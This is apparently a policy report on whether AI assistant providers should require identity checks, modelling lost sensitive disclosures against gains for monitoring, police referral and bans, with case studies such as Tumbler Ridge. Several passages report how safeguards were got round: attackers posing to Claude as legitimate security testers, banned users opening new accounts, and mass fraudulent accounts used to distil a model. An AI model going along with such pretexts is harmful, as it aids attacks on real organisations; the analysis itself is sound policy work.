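That estimate depends heavily on one article, the page on Hamas, whose views rose sharply during the Gaza wars of November 2012 and July 2014. When Penney removed that page's data, the immediate drop shrank to 24%, but the long-term trend reversed. Views had been rising by 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. With the page included, the trend did not change significantly. The evidence is therefore stronger for a sudden drop than for a lasting one.

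The Signpost noted that the data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual move could explain some of the long decline but not a sudden fall in June. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 is a better explanation for part of the sudden fall. It probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, so views may have been unusually high just before the revelations and would have fallen anyway. Penney compared the terrorism articles with articles on other security topics and with Wikipedia's most popular pages. These comparisons help rule out a general loss of readers, but they are less useful for ruling out the effect of a surge of interest in terrorism.

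Self-reports are consistent with this. In a survey described by Strategic Study India (2016), about 87% of American adults had heard of the revelations. Of those, about a third said they had changed their habits online or on the phone, and 13% said they had avoided certain terms online.

An ID check could deter people more than these revelations did. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) explains that people tend to expect mass surveillance to provoke little reaction because, unlike a police car parked beside the road, it doesn't signal interest in anyone in particular. A request for the nurse's passport is more like the police car, especially if it comes just after she has mentioned opioids.

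### Testing the effect of feeling watched

Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, avoided the problem of coincidental news by running an experiment. They recruited a representative sample of 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland and contacted them 19 times over six weeks in 2023. Each time, each participant had a 70% chance of seeing a notice about data use and a news article that discussed the tracking of people's data. Otherwise they saw a notice and an article on the same topic that left tracking out. For example, one article reported on new abortion bans in US states, while the version about tracking described women deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used against them.

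After reading, participants said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the topic and chose whether to search for information about it and paste in a link. For some topics, they also chose whether to answer a personal question. The study compared each participant's responses with their own responses under other conditions.

| Outcome | Effect of reading about tracking |
|---|---|
| Comfort with sharing an opinion, on a scale of 1 to 5 | −0.17 points |
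| Odds of searching and pasting a link | −13% |
| Odds of answering a personal question | −23% |

All three effects were statistically significant. Answering the personal question comes closest to a real disclosure, although the question was about matters such as COVID-19 vaccination, not crimes. A 23% fall in the odds of answering means a smaller percentage fall in the share of people who answer. If 80% would normally answer, about 75.5% would answer after reading about tracking, which makes d roughly 6%.

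Feeling watched may not have caused these changes. The articles raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, about a quarter of the fall in their comfort with sharing opinions. A woman who read that prosecutors might use women's health data may have pictured the consequences more vividly without feeling more closely watched. In the terms used earlier, the article may have raised r or C but not i. The analysis excluded two of the 19 topics because their articles had not increased the sense of being watched, which may make the result look slightly stronger than it is.

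The effects did not clearly grow as people saw more articles about tracking. Those who happened to see more were somewhat less willing to search, but not detectably less willing to share opinions or answer personal questions. Because most participants happened to see about 13 such articles, the experiment had little power to detect a cumulative effect. The results do suggest that a reminder of tracking affects what people do soon afterwards, so an ID check may matter most for the conversation that follows it.

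Other research on surveillance has produced mixed results. Festic and colleagues cite Mak and colleagues' study of 504 people in Hong Kong, which found that the 2020 national security law had no direct effect on what people expressed on Facebook. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but they responded by managing their privacy more carefully, and they became more politically engaged. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (2025), Saha describes research in which some people who knew researchers were monitoring their social media accounts posted less often, showed less emotion and chose more "appropriate" language.

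### Where users of AI assistants can go

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published figures on how many users refused its checks, cancelled a subscription or moved elsewhere after the changes of 2026. Total user numbers would be of little help. If a company asks one user in 1,000 for ID and half of those asked leave, it loses 0.05% of its users, which a day's ordinary growth could offset. Complaints are also a poor measure, because they come from people angry enough to write in public, and someone who has decided to conceal a relapse is unlikely to do that.

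Users who object to a check can switch to another company's assistant or to a model they download and run themselves. Conversations with a downloaded model can stay on the user's computer, where no company can connect them to a name or review them for signs of harm. As of late 2026, the best downloadable models are only some months behind the leading closed models, so quality is no longer much of an obstacle to switching.

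Inconvenience is a bigger obstacle. The strongest downloadable models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, so most people running a model at home would have to use a smaller, weaker one. Many would instead use a website that hosts a large model, and that website would then hold their conversations. People with technical skill and a strong reason to hide, including cautious professionals and competent criminals, can overcome these difficulties most easily. The nurse, who wants an answer tonight, is more likely to try another company's assistant or give up.

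### Leaving and staying silent

A provider loses a disclosure whether the user leaves or stays and says nothing, but the user may lose much less by leaving. Suppose that a share L of the people with something sensitive to say leave because of a check, and a share s of those who stay keep quiet. The share of disclosures the provider loses is

d = L + (1 − L) × s

If a share m of those who leave get equally good help elsewhere, the share of people who go without help is only d − L × m.

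In a hypothetical group of 100 people who would have asked an assistant a sensitive question, an identity check drives away 20. Of the 80 who stay, eight don't ask, so the provider loses 28 disclosures. If a third of the 20 who left find help elsewhere, roughly the share of lost Pornhub searches that moved to XVideos, about 21 people go without help. If 90% of the 20 find it, ten people go without, including the eight who stayed but didn't ask.

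Whether people leave a service or stay and say less seems to depend on whether they have somewhere else to go. When adult sites began checking visitors, many switched to a rival that did not. On the Korean nickname forum, the number of people posting each day barely changed in the first weeks, but they posted less. Users of AI assistants have plenty of alternatives today, so they would be more likely to leave. If every large provider introduced the same check, more people would probably stay and say less.

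Leaving can also harm users if the new service is worse. A foreign site with few safeguards might tell the nurse that her old dose is fine, or encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

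## What providers' records show about monitoring and accountability

When people leave an AI service or tell it less, its reviewers have fewer chances to notice that someone is planning harm. Verifying users' identities could partly make up for this by helping the provider act on the warnings it still receives. How much it helps depends on the steps between an alarming message and a call to the police, which OpenAI has described in some detail.

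### From a flagged message to a call to the police

OpenAI's monitoring begins with software, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, look for signs of violence and other prohibited uses. Other tools compare files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Trained staff then review what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

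| Step | What the provider needs | What a proven name adds |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | The words, the files and the pattern of use | Nothing |
| Human review | The context of the words | Little, unless the user claims a particular job |
| Ban | A way to recognise the same person's other accounts | A match that a new email address doesn't defeat |
| Referral to police | Enough detail to find the user | A name without any tracing, though not always a location |
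| Alert to a chosen contact | Contact details that the user supplied in advance | Nothing |

If a man asks which poisons a coroner would miss, software can flag the question and a reviewer can judge it without knowing who he is. A reviewer who had his name could in principle search court records for a restraining order against him. OpenAI doesn't describe doing this, and it would be far more intrusive than reading the conversation.

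A user's name is also of limited use to the police because it doesn't show where the user is. When OpenAI disclosed its referral policy in August 2025, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked which police force the company would call, since it could choose the local one only if it knew the user's location. A passport usually shows no current address, and a driving licence may show an old one. In an emergency, the user's network address may be more useful than either document for sending officers to the right town.

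Under the August 2025 policy in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team would review conversations in which users planned to harm others, and might refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Even so, Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were incensed to learn that the company scanned their conversations and might call the police.

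Research on soldiers gives OpenAI's distinction some support, since fewer of them reported suicidal thoughts when doing so could lead to a referral. But OpenAI soon made an exception for children. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. To do this, OpenAI needs to know the user's age and whom to call, and a linked parental account supplies both without requiring the user to show a passport.

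OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users nominate another adult to be alerted if they may be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must accept within a week. If software detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Human reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. The alert tells the contact that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but it includes no transcript.

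Trusted Contact lets the user choose who would act on what she says, but it doesn't lower the chance that someone will. Having that choice should make the prospect much less frightening than a visit from the police. People who confide in a chatbot because they have no one else may have nobody to nominate, and an ID check wouldn't solve that problem either.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

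In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and then six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. The case has done more than any other to persuade people that AI companies should know who their users are and tell the police about the dangerous ones, so it matters what the company lacked when it made its decision.

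OpenAI's software flagged her account in June 2025. The victims' families say it did so for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). About a dozen employees reportedly debated what to do, and some urged executives to warn the Canadian police (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*). Company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk, Mother Jones (2026) reported, and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone outside the company.

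Accounts differ on who made that decision. In 30 lawsuits filed in September, people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. No court has yet tested either account.

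Neither side says that OpenAI held back because it didn't know who she was. The plaintiffs say its investigators had already judged the threat credible, while OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold. In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that it had not seen "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). She added that the company had since relaxed its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police, so it could have done so in 2025 with the information it already had.

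OpenAI probably had a good idea of who she was, too. If its investigators did want to call the RCMP, they must have believed she was in Canada. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI discovered a second account after the shooter's name became public. Harrison Dupré infers from this that the second account used her real name. That is reasonable but not certain, since the news could have prompted a search that matched her email address or some other detail.

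Van Rootselaar's second account is the best evidence in this case for identity checks. She opened it after the ban and kept using ChatGPT, and OpenAI's system for recognising returning offenders did not detect her. If the company had required a passport from every new user and checked it against a list of people it had banned, she would have needed someone else's document or another service.

If she did register under her real name, OpenAI might have caught her without checking identity documents, by comparing the names that users type at sign-up. The families allege that the company instead told users with deactivated accounts how to register again immediately with a different email address. Harrison Dupré quotes the message, which refers to the "deletion" of an account, so OpenAI may have written it for people who had closed their own accounts. Even so, if OpenAI sent it to people it had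 banned, correcting that would be simpler than checking passports.

Keeping her out would also have ended the conversations without necessarily ending the plan. While she was using the second account, OpenAI still had a chance to flag her again and decide differently. A ban with no police referral removes both the assistant's help and the provider's chance to notice further warning signs, so a ban protects people mainly when the assistant's answers would have helped with the attack or when the provider also tells the police.

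A call to the police might have made a difference, but nobody can be sure. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, and *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's claim that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". After the shooting, the RCMP said that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to their owner. With a name, the police could have connected the conversations to that history, and the combination might have alarmed them more than either alone. This is a benefit of knowing who is speaking, and OpenAI could probably have provided the name from an ordinary account.

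People closest to the case have mostly proposed remedies that concern who decides and by what standard. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. A reporting duty overseen by an outside regulator would address both complaints, and a company could comply with it without verifying anyone's identity.

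### Banned users, scattered accounts and deterrence

Organised groups use thousands of accounts, far more than the one extra account Van Rootselaar needed. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on its answers. Each account in such a scheme may not look very suspicious on its own, so a provider that judges accounts separately will miss the pattern.

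Anthropic connected the accounts through their network addresses, the technical details of their requests and the infrastructure they shared. This shows that a provider can sometimes link scattered activity without verified names. But threat reports describe only the groups that a company caught, so they can't show how often these methods fail.

Requiring identification would hinder such schemes, because 24,000 passports are much harder to obtain than 24,000 email addresses. This is a strong argument for some kind of check on people who open accounts in bulk, but a weaker one for collecting names, since the provider needs to know only that two accounts belong to the same person. The argument hardly applies to the nurse, who has one account and no reason to want another.

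Determined groups can also get past identity checks. In a threat report published in August 2025, Anthropic described North Korean workers who used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical interviews and then do the work at large American technology companies. These workers were hired even though employers normally check the identity of new staff. The same report described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. The report doesn't show whether an ID check would have stopped this person or whether they would have bought a stolen document to pass it.

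A name on file might also discourage people from misusing an assistant. The closest test of this is South Korea's real-name law, and people who had been swearing before the law were about as likely to swear again after it. Deterrence is probably weakest for the users it is most important to find, because someone who expects to die in an attack, or to be caught within the hour, has little to fear from being identified afterwards. Harrison Dupré reports that Phoenix Ikner, who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, had discussed a possible shooting there with ChatGPT and asked it how to turn off a gun's safety catch minutes before he opened fire.

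People who plan to go on with their lives have more to lose from being identified. A man who uses an assistant to write threatening messages to a former girlfriend, or a clerk who uses one to forge invoices, might well stop if the company had his name. Such cases are far more common than mass shootings. But there is little direct evidence on whether identification deters these users, because nobody counts the threats that people decide not to write. Some of them would move to another service instead.

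### When a user claims to be a professional

Verifying users' identities can help reviewers and models decide whether to believe what users say about themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their requests looked much like those of real security testers, so the text alone could not show whether they were telling the truth, but a check on who employed them might have.

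Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations that want certain advanced models through its API to verify themselves with a government ID from one of their members. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity and get help with work that ChatGPT might otherwise refuse. It has also offered less restricted models to vetted biology institutions. Anthropic asks some users for ID when they try to use certain capabilities.

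These programmes should discourage very few people from speaking openly. A security tester who verifies her identity to analyse a virus has no reason to be ashamed of the request, and her employer may have told her to make it. Anyone who declines verification can still use the ordinary service. Verification also lets the provider offer help with dangerous tasks to people who have a legitimate use for it and refuse everyone else.

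Keeping verified work separate from a person's other conversations is important. Suppose a biologist verifies her account to get help with a pathogen and later asks the same assistant about her drinking. Her legal name would then be attached to both subjects, although only the first justified the check. A separate account for verified work, or a rule that the name applies only to the restricted tool, would avoid this with little loss of security.

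The programmes are too new, and providers have published too little about them, to show how many attacks they prevent. Verification proves who a person is but not what she intends, and a legitimate employee can misuse her access or lose control of it. Attackers can also use models without being verified themselves. In November 2026 CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. When access is resold, the genuine name in the provider's records may belong to someone other than the attacker.

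A criminal gang can buy resold access as a business expense, but the nurse wouldn't know where to find it. A general ID requirement could therefore stop a large share of ordinary disclosures but only a small share of misuse by organised criminals.

### Warnings from careless people

Monitoring depends heavily on people disclosing things against their own interests. In February 2026, CNN reported on an example from one of OpenAI's threat reports. A Chinese law enforcement official had used ChatGPT like a diary, recording details of a covert campaign to intimidate Chinese dissidents abroad. OpenAI's investigators learned about the campaign from these entries. If the company had asked for his passport, he would almost certainly not have written them, and it would have known his name at most.

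OpenAI's more flexible referral criteria make users' unguarded remarks even more useful to reviewers. If reviewers no longer need a user to state a target, means and time, they have to piece together the risk from hints spread over many conversations, which users can easily leave out. A man who has just shown his driving licence may still ask about gun laws but not mention how much he hates his brother-in-law, and without that context reviewers would have little reason to think his question signals a risk.

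But identification could spare reviewers some false alarms, as the surveys of teenagers suggested. An invented example shows how the two effects might balance. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's 100 million users describe a serious plan to hurt someone. Software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of all other users. Reviewers report 80% of the serious cases they see and 1% of the harmless ones to the police. Suppose also that an ID check stops a quarter of the serious planners, and half of the people who are joking, writing fiction or venting, from writing anything alarming.

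| | No ID check | ID check |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals of people with a serious plan | 720 | 540 |
| Referrals of harmless people | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of referrals that are serious | 42% | 52% |
| Serious planners the police can find | 576 | 513 |

The last row assumes that the police can find 80% of the people behind ordinary accounts and 95% of those with a verified name. They still find fewer dangerous people after the check, because they hear about fewer. Identification helps them find more only if it stops less than about 16% of serious planners from revealing their plans (1 − 0.80/0.95). This limit is higher when ordinary accounts are harder to trace, and would be 47% if the police could find only half of the people behind them.

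In this example, the check halves the number of harmless people who face a referral, to 500, but each of those 500 is worse off than before. The police may give up on a vague threat from an account with a false name and a foreign network address, but if they have a legal name, they will probably visit the person. An officer expecting a killer can frighten or injure someone who was only writing a crime novel, and the visit may stay on police files even after everyone has accepted the explanation.

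Some false alarms may be deliberate. In a post about the August 2025 policy, Slashdot asked how OpenAI would stop people from impersonating someone and typing violent threats to get the police sent to the victim's home. An ID check would make it harder to open an account in a stranger's name. But if a husband got into his wife's verified account, the police would have less reason to doubt that the threats were hers.

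Improving the reviewing is the surest way to reduce false alarms. In the example, if reviewers wrongly referred one harmless person in 200 instead of one in 100, harmless referrals would fall from 1,000 to 500. The ID check would achieve the same reduction, but better reviewing would do so without leading any serious planners to stop disclosing their plans. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts assess difficult cases, which may help. It has also widened its criteria, which will catch more people like Van Rootselaar, along with more who do not intend to act on what they write.

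### How often police and courts get the conversations

Governments made few formal requests for ChatGPT users' data in the early years. They asked OpenAI for user information 71 times in the second half of 2024, and the company handed over data from 132 accounts, according to an October 2025 Forbes report. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the end of that period, or roughly four million for every request. The number of requests has probably grown a lot since then, because the service has several times as many users and investigators have learned that chats can be useful evidence.

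Reports that a company initiates can be far more numerous. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. Wired found that OpenAI sent the clearing house 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the first half of 2024. Companies often detect this material by matching files, so most of these reports probably came from users' uploads rather than from anything users confided.

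OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable count of its referrals for violence. O'Leary promised the Canadian government transparency about reporting to law enforcement, and a yearly total would be a good start. Adding the number of cases in which the police couldn't find the user would make it more useful, because that number would show how often they needed a verified name and didn't have one. A provider could publish it without revealing anything about any individual.

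In a case Forbes described, an undercover agent from the US Department of Homeland Security was talking to a man suspected of running child abuse websites, whose name investigators did not know. He mentioned some prompts he had given ChatGPT, and the government obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to say who had entered them. In the end, it identified a suspect from what he had told the agent about his own life. Pseudonymity slowed the investigators but did not stop them, partly because he shared personal details as freely as the people in the studies of public chat logs.

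American investigators can generally get basic account details, including a name, with a subpoena, which a judge need not approve in advance. They generally need a warrant for the contents of messages. An ID check would therefore put a user's verified legal name among the less protected records, which users may not expect. A subpoena could then identify the user directly, instead of yielding only an email account name such as "sunflower88" that investigators would have to trace.

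Conversations with AI assistants have little special legal protection. Legal privilege usually lets people keep what they told their therapist or lawyer out of court. Bradley Heppner, who faced fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare material about his defence. In *United States v. Heppner* in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of New York ruled that lawyer-client privilege did not protect this material from prosecutors, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the government.

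In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan issued a ruling more favorable to the user in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A plaintiff without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and her opponents sought the material. The judge ruled that the material was protected as preparation for a lawsuit, and that using ChatGPT did not amount to disclosing it to an opponent because ChatGPT is a tool. The two rulings differ in both facts and reasoning, and neither would help the nurse, who was asking for medical advice and not preparing for court.

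Courts can also order the release of conversations from people who have nothing to do with a case. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in The New York Times's copyright suit against the company. Removing the details gives users some protection, and an ID check wouldn't weaken it as long as the user's name is stored separately from the conversations. But software can miss an identifying detail, such as a mention of a nurse's ward and town.

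OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, the province's Attorney General, Niki Sharma, told reporters in September. On 3 December, in the lawsuits over the shooting, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of California rejected the company's request to keep the conversations sealed, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and noted that the media had already reported much of the material. Corley also rejected OpenAI's argument based on the Stored Communications Act, which limits what online services may disclose.

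Corley ordered the release for 8 December, with redactions for advice on weapons or explosives and for some identifying information. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the order covers the suits by victims, their families and the province. The public has an unusually strong interest in these conversations, and their author is dead, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether a court would publish a living person's questions about opioids. It may still frighten people who have never heard of a subpoena, because it makes the harm from disclosure easy to picture.

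For many users, the greatest legal risk is that a court could make them hand over their own chat history, without involving the company. In a custody dispute, a father's lawyer can ask the court to make the mother produce her chats, just as he might ask for her text messages. She can't refuse on the ground that her account has no verified name, since everyone in the courtroom knows the account is hers. A legal privilege for some conversations with assistants would protect her in that situation.

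## What different identification rules would cost and buy

When a provider requires users to identify themselves, it receives fewer disclosures but has a name for each one. A short calculation shows how much having a name must improve the response to a disclosure for the requirement to protect people overall.

### The break-even point

Suppose N people would disclose something if they didn't have to prove who they were. Let a₀ be the chance that such a disclosure leads to effective action without a proven name, and a₁ the chance with one. Effective action means anything that really helps the speaker or protects a victim, from a good reply to a visit from the police. After an ID rule, only (1 − d) × N people disclose, so the rule produces more effective actions only if

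(1 − d) × N × a₁ > N × a₀

d < 1 − a₀/a₁

When a man tells an assistant that he wants to die, the assistant helps him through its reply, and knowing his legal name doesn't improve that reply. So a₁ is about equal to a₀, the break-even point is zero, and any loss of disclosures is a net loss. Sending help to his home would be an exception, but a contact he chose in advance could be alerted without checking his ID.

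For threats against other people, by contrast, the break-even point is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 60%, if we assume that a₀ is 0.2 and a₁ is 0.5. Identification would then lead to a greater number of effective actions as long as it silenced fewer than 60% of the people who would otherwise have revealed a plan.

Those values are generous to identification. A name mainly helps the police find the writer. The other steps between a flagged message and effective action affect a₀ and a₁ equally, so a₀/a₁ is roughly the chance of finding the person behind an ordinary account divided by the chance of finding someone with a verified name. If the police can find 95% of people with verified names, a break-even point of 60% implies that they can find only 38% of people with ordinary accounts. If they can find 80% of people with ordinary accounts, as in the earlier referral example, the break-even point is only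 16%.

The next table shows the change in effective actions for every 1,000 disclosures that people would have made without an ID rule. It uses three values of d from research outside AI. The low value, 6%, comes from the Swiss experiment on reading about tracking. The middle value, 21%, comes from British troops who gave their names under a promise of confidentiality. The high value, 65%, comes from American soldiers who filled in the Army's own form. The values of a₀ and a₁ are assumptions.

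| Share of disclosures lost (d) | Suicidal thoughts (a₀ = a₁ = 0.2) | Threats, if a name helps a lot (0.2 rises to 0.5) | Threats, if a name helps a little (0.2 rises to 0.2375) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | −12 | +270 | +23 |
| 21% | −42 | +195 | −12 |
| 65% | −130 | −25 | −117 |

At the middle value, whether identification helps against threats depends on how hard ordinary accounts are to trace, which no provider is known to have published.

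### Lost help and deterrence

Suicidal thoughts are also far more common than threats. For a service with 100 million weekly users, this example assumes that 1,000 would reveal a serious plan to hurt someone in a given week. About 150,000 would show signs of suicidal planning, at the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025. The table applies the same d to both groups and uses the generous values for threats.

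| d | Extra effective actions against threats | Conversations with suicidal users lost | Conversations lost per extra action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 270 | 9,000 | 33 |
| 21% | 195 | 31,500 | 162 |
| 65% | −25 | 97,500 | No gain |

With a d of 21%, the rule is worth having only if one extra action against a threat does more good than about 160 conversations with suicidal users. Suppose one such action in ten saves a life. The rule would then save lives overall only if fewer than about one in 1,600 of the lost conversations would have saved a life. Nobody knows whether the true rate is that low. Some of the conversations might do harm, so losing those would be a benefit. If a third of the silenced users found equally good help elsewhere, the break-even number of conversations would fall from 162 to 108. Including the nurse, and everyone else who needs advice about drugs, drinking or a violent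 partner, would raise it again.

Deterrence needs its own term. Some people might drop a plan because the company has their name. The calculation so far counts them among the lost disclosures, although their silence is a gain. If g is the share of planners who give up, and each of them counts as one effective action, the condition becomes

d < 1 − (a₀ − g)/a₁

An assumed g of 5% would raise the break-even point from 60% to 70% if a name helps a lot, and from 16% to 37% if it helps a little. Deterrence could therefore matter more than tracing. But the little evidence available doesn't support even 5%, because South Koreans who had been swearing online kept swearing at about the same rate after the real-name law. Also, a planner who takes his questions to another chatbot hasn't given up.

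### Why an average d misleads

The condition assumes that the people who fall silent are a random sample of those who would have spoken, which is almost certainly false. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 threats are vague and 400 are specific enough to act on. For a vague threat, the chance of effective action is 0.1 without a name and 0.25 with one. For a specific threat, it is 0.35 without a name and 0.875 with one. The averages are still 0.2 without names and 0.5 with them, so there would be 200 effective actions without an ID rule. In each row below, the rule silences half of the 1,000 people, less than the 60% break-even point.

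| Who falls silent | Vague threats lost | Specific threats lost | Effective actions with ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 300 | 200 | 250 |
| Mostly people with specific plans | 180 | 320 | 175 |
| Mostly people with vague threats | 480 | 20 | 363 |

An ID rule can therefore be a clear success or a failure at the same value of d. People with specific plans have more to lose and so more reason to hide them, but people who are joking have almost no reason to type a threat under their own name. The evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger.

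It is clearer which people seeking help an identification rule would deter. Among clients of Oregon's HIV clinics, infected gay men were especially likely to say that they would have stayed away without anonymity. Suppose that 1,000 people have a sensitive question, and that 900 of them risk only embarrassment while 100 risk losing a job, custody of a child or their freedom. If the rule deters 5% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one, the average share deterred (d) is 11.5%. A provider might consider that tolerable, even though the rule would have deterred most of the people with the most to lose.

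### Four possible rules

Providers and legislators can choose among rules that differ in which users must identify themselves and what those users must reveal. The values of d in this table are judgments based on the earlier evidence, because nobody has measured d for an AI assistant.

| Rule | Likely d | Accountability that remains | Who is wrongly shut out | What thieves could take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
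| ID for everyone | 10–25% overall, perhaps 40–65% where exposure could bring punishment | A name for every account; bans are hard to evade | Adults with no valid document to hand | Almost every user's ID |
| ID for flagged accounts or risky capabilities | Under 5% overall, possibly over half of those asked | A name for each user who complies | Flagged users who can't or won't comply | The IDs of a small group |
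| Age estimated from behaviour | Under 5% | As now | Adults taken for children | Selfies and IDs from adults who appeal |
| Attribute proof | 2–10% if users believe it, close to that of full ID if they don't | As now; bans are easy to evade | Adults without a suitable phone or document | Documents held by whoever checks ages |

### Stolen documents

Requiring ID from everyone shuts out some people who badly need help, such as a woman whose violent husband withholds her passport. It also creates the largest collection of documents to steal.

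In September 2025, attackers broke into the systems of a customer service contractor for the chat platform Discord. Discord said they may have obtained photographs of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users (*Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service*, 2025). The attackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million such photographs, a figure Discord disputes (Dissent, *Discord Confirms 70,000 Government IDs Exposed in Third-Party Breach*, 2025).

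The contractor had the photographs because it reviewed appeals about users' ages. A service that estimates ages from behaviour also needs an appeals process, so it may collect IDs from people whose ages it gets wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that Discord later ran a small test with Persona, the company that checks documents for OpenAI and Anthropic, in which information could be stored for up to seven days.

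A much larger breach followed in 2026. IDScan.net, a Louisiana company whose technology checks more than 21 million IDs a month, admitted that an intruder had access to part of its systems from 4 April to 2 September. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) reported that a criminal marketplace had been selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that the company's filing lists only 13 million people, so the number of victims is uncertain. Some scans included infrared and ultraviolet images, which forgers could use to make licences that fool ID-checking machines.

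By default, IDScan.net kept every record, and customers on its cheapest plan couldn't change that. Krebs also describes an industry group's review of 26 companies that read or check IDs, mostly at kiosks and counters. Ten published nothing about how long they keep the images. Six members of Congress wrote to IDScan.net, Persona and three other companies on 23 November to ask about their security. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the lawmakers were worried about fraud and also about foreign governments, which could use data linked to official documents to help work out how Americans behave.

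Deleting ID documents quickly limits what a thief can take in a short break-in, but it helps much less against one who copies images as they arrive, as Krebs concluded the intruder at IDScan.net was doing. Suppose a company checks 100 million IDs, spread evenly over a year, and deletes each one after seven days. A thief who breaks in for a single day finds about 1.9 million. One who also copies new ones for 151 days leaves with about 43 million, and even immediate deletion would not stop the copying.

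The worst breach for an assistant's users would connect their names to their conversations. A thief who steals the nurse's passport photograph can impersonate her but learns nothing about her relapse. Discord said its attackers saw no messages except those with support staff. Keeping identity documents with one company and conversations with another offers similar protection, as long as no shared account number lets a thief match them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warned that smaller chatbot companies have weaker incentives to protect such data and might be tempted to use it for advertising.

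### Asking only flagged users

A rule that applies only to flagged accounts or risky capabilities avoids most of these drawbacks because few people have to show ID. Suppose 1% of users have to show ID and half of them stop making sensitive disclosures, while 2% of the others become more careful because they heard about the rule. The overall d is then about 2.5%, and most of it comes from people the provider never asked for ID. Explaining exactly what triggers a check could reassure many of them, but it would also tell dangerous users what to avoid.

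This is probably the best of the four rules when the trigger is a risky capability, such as help with analysing computer viruses, because the people it affects have little sensitive information to disclose.

Asking for identification works less well when an alarming message triggers the request. The provider already has that first warning, but a man planning to kill his wife is unlikely to send a photo of his passport when asked. If 10% of such people comply, and a name raises the chance of effective action from 0.2 to 0.5, the average chance rises only to 0.23. The request also warns the other 90% that someone has noticed them. If a threat is serious enough to need a name, the provider would do better to refer the case with whatever details it already has.

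People with an innocent explanation and a strong wish to keep their accounts are the most likely to comply. A novelist researching poisons might send her passport, which would at least clear her. The nurse might give up her account instead, because she wants to hide her explanation.

### Estimating ages from behaviour

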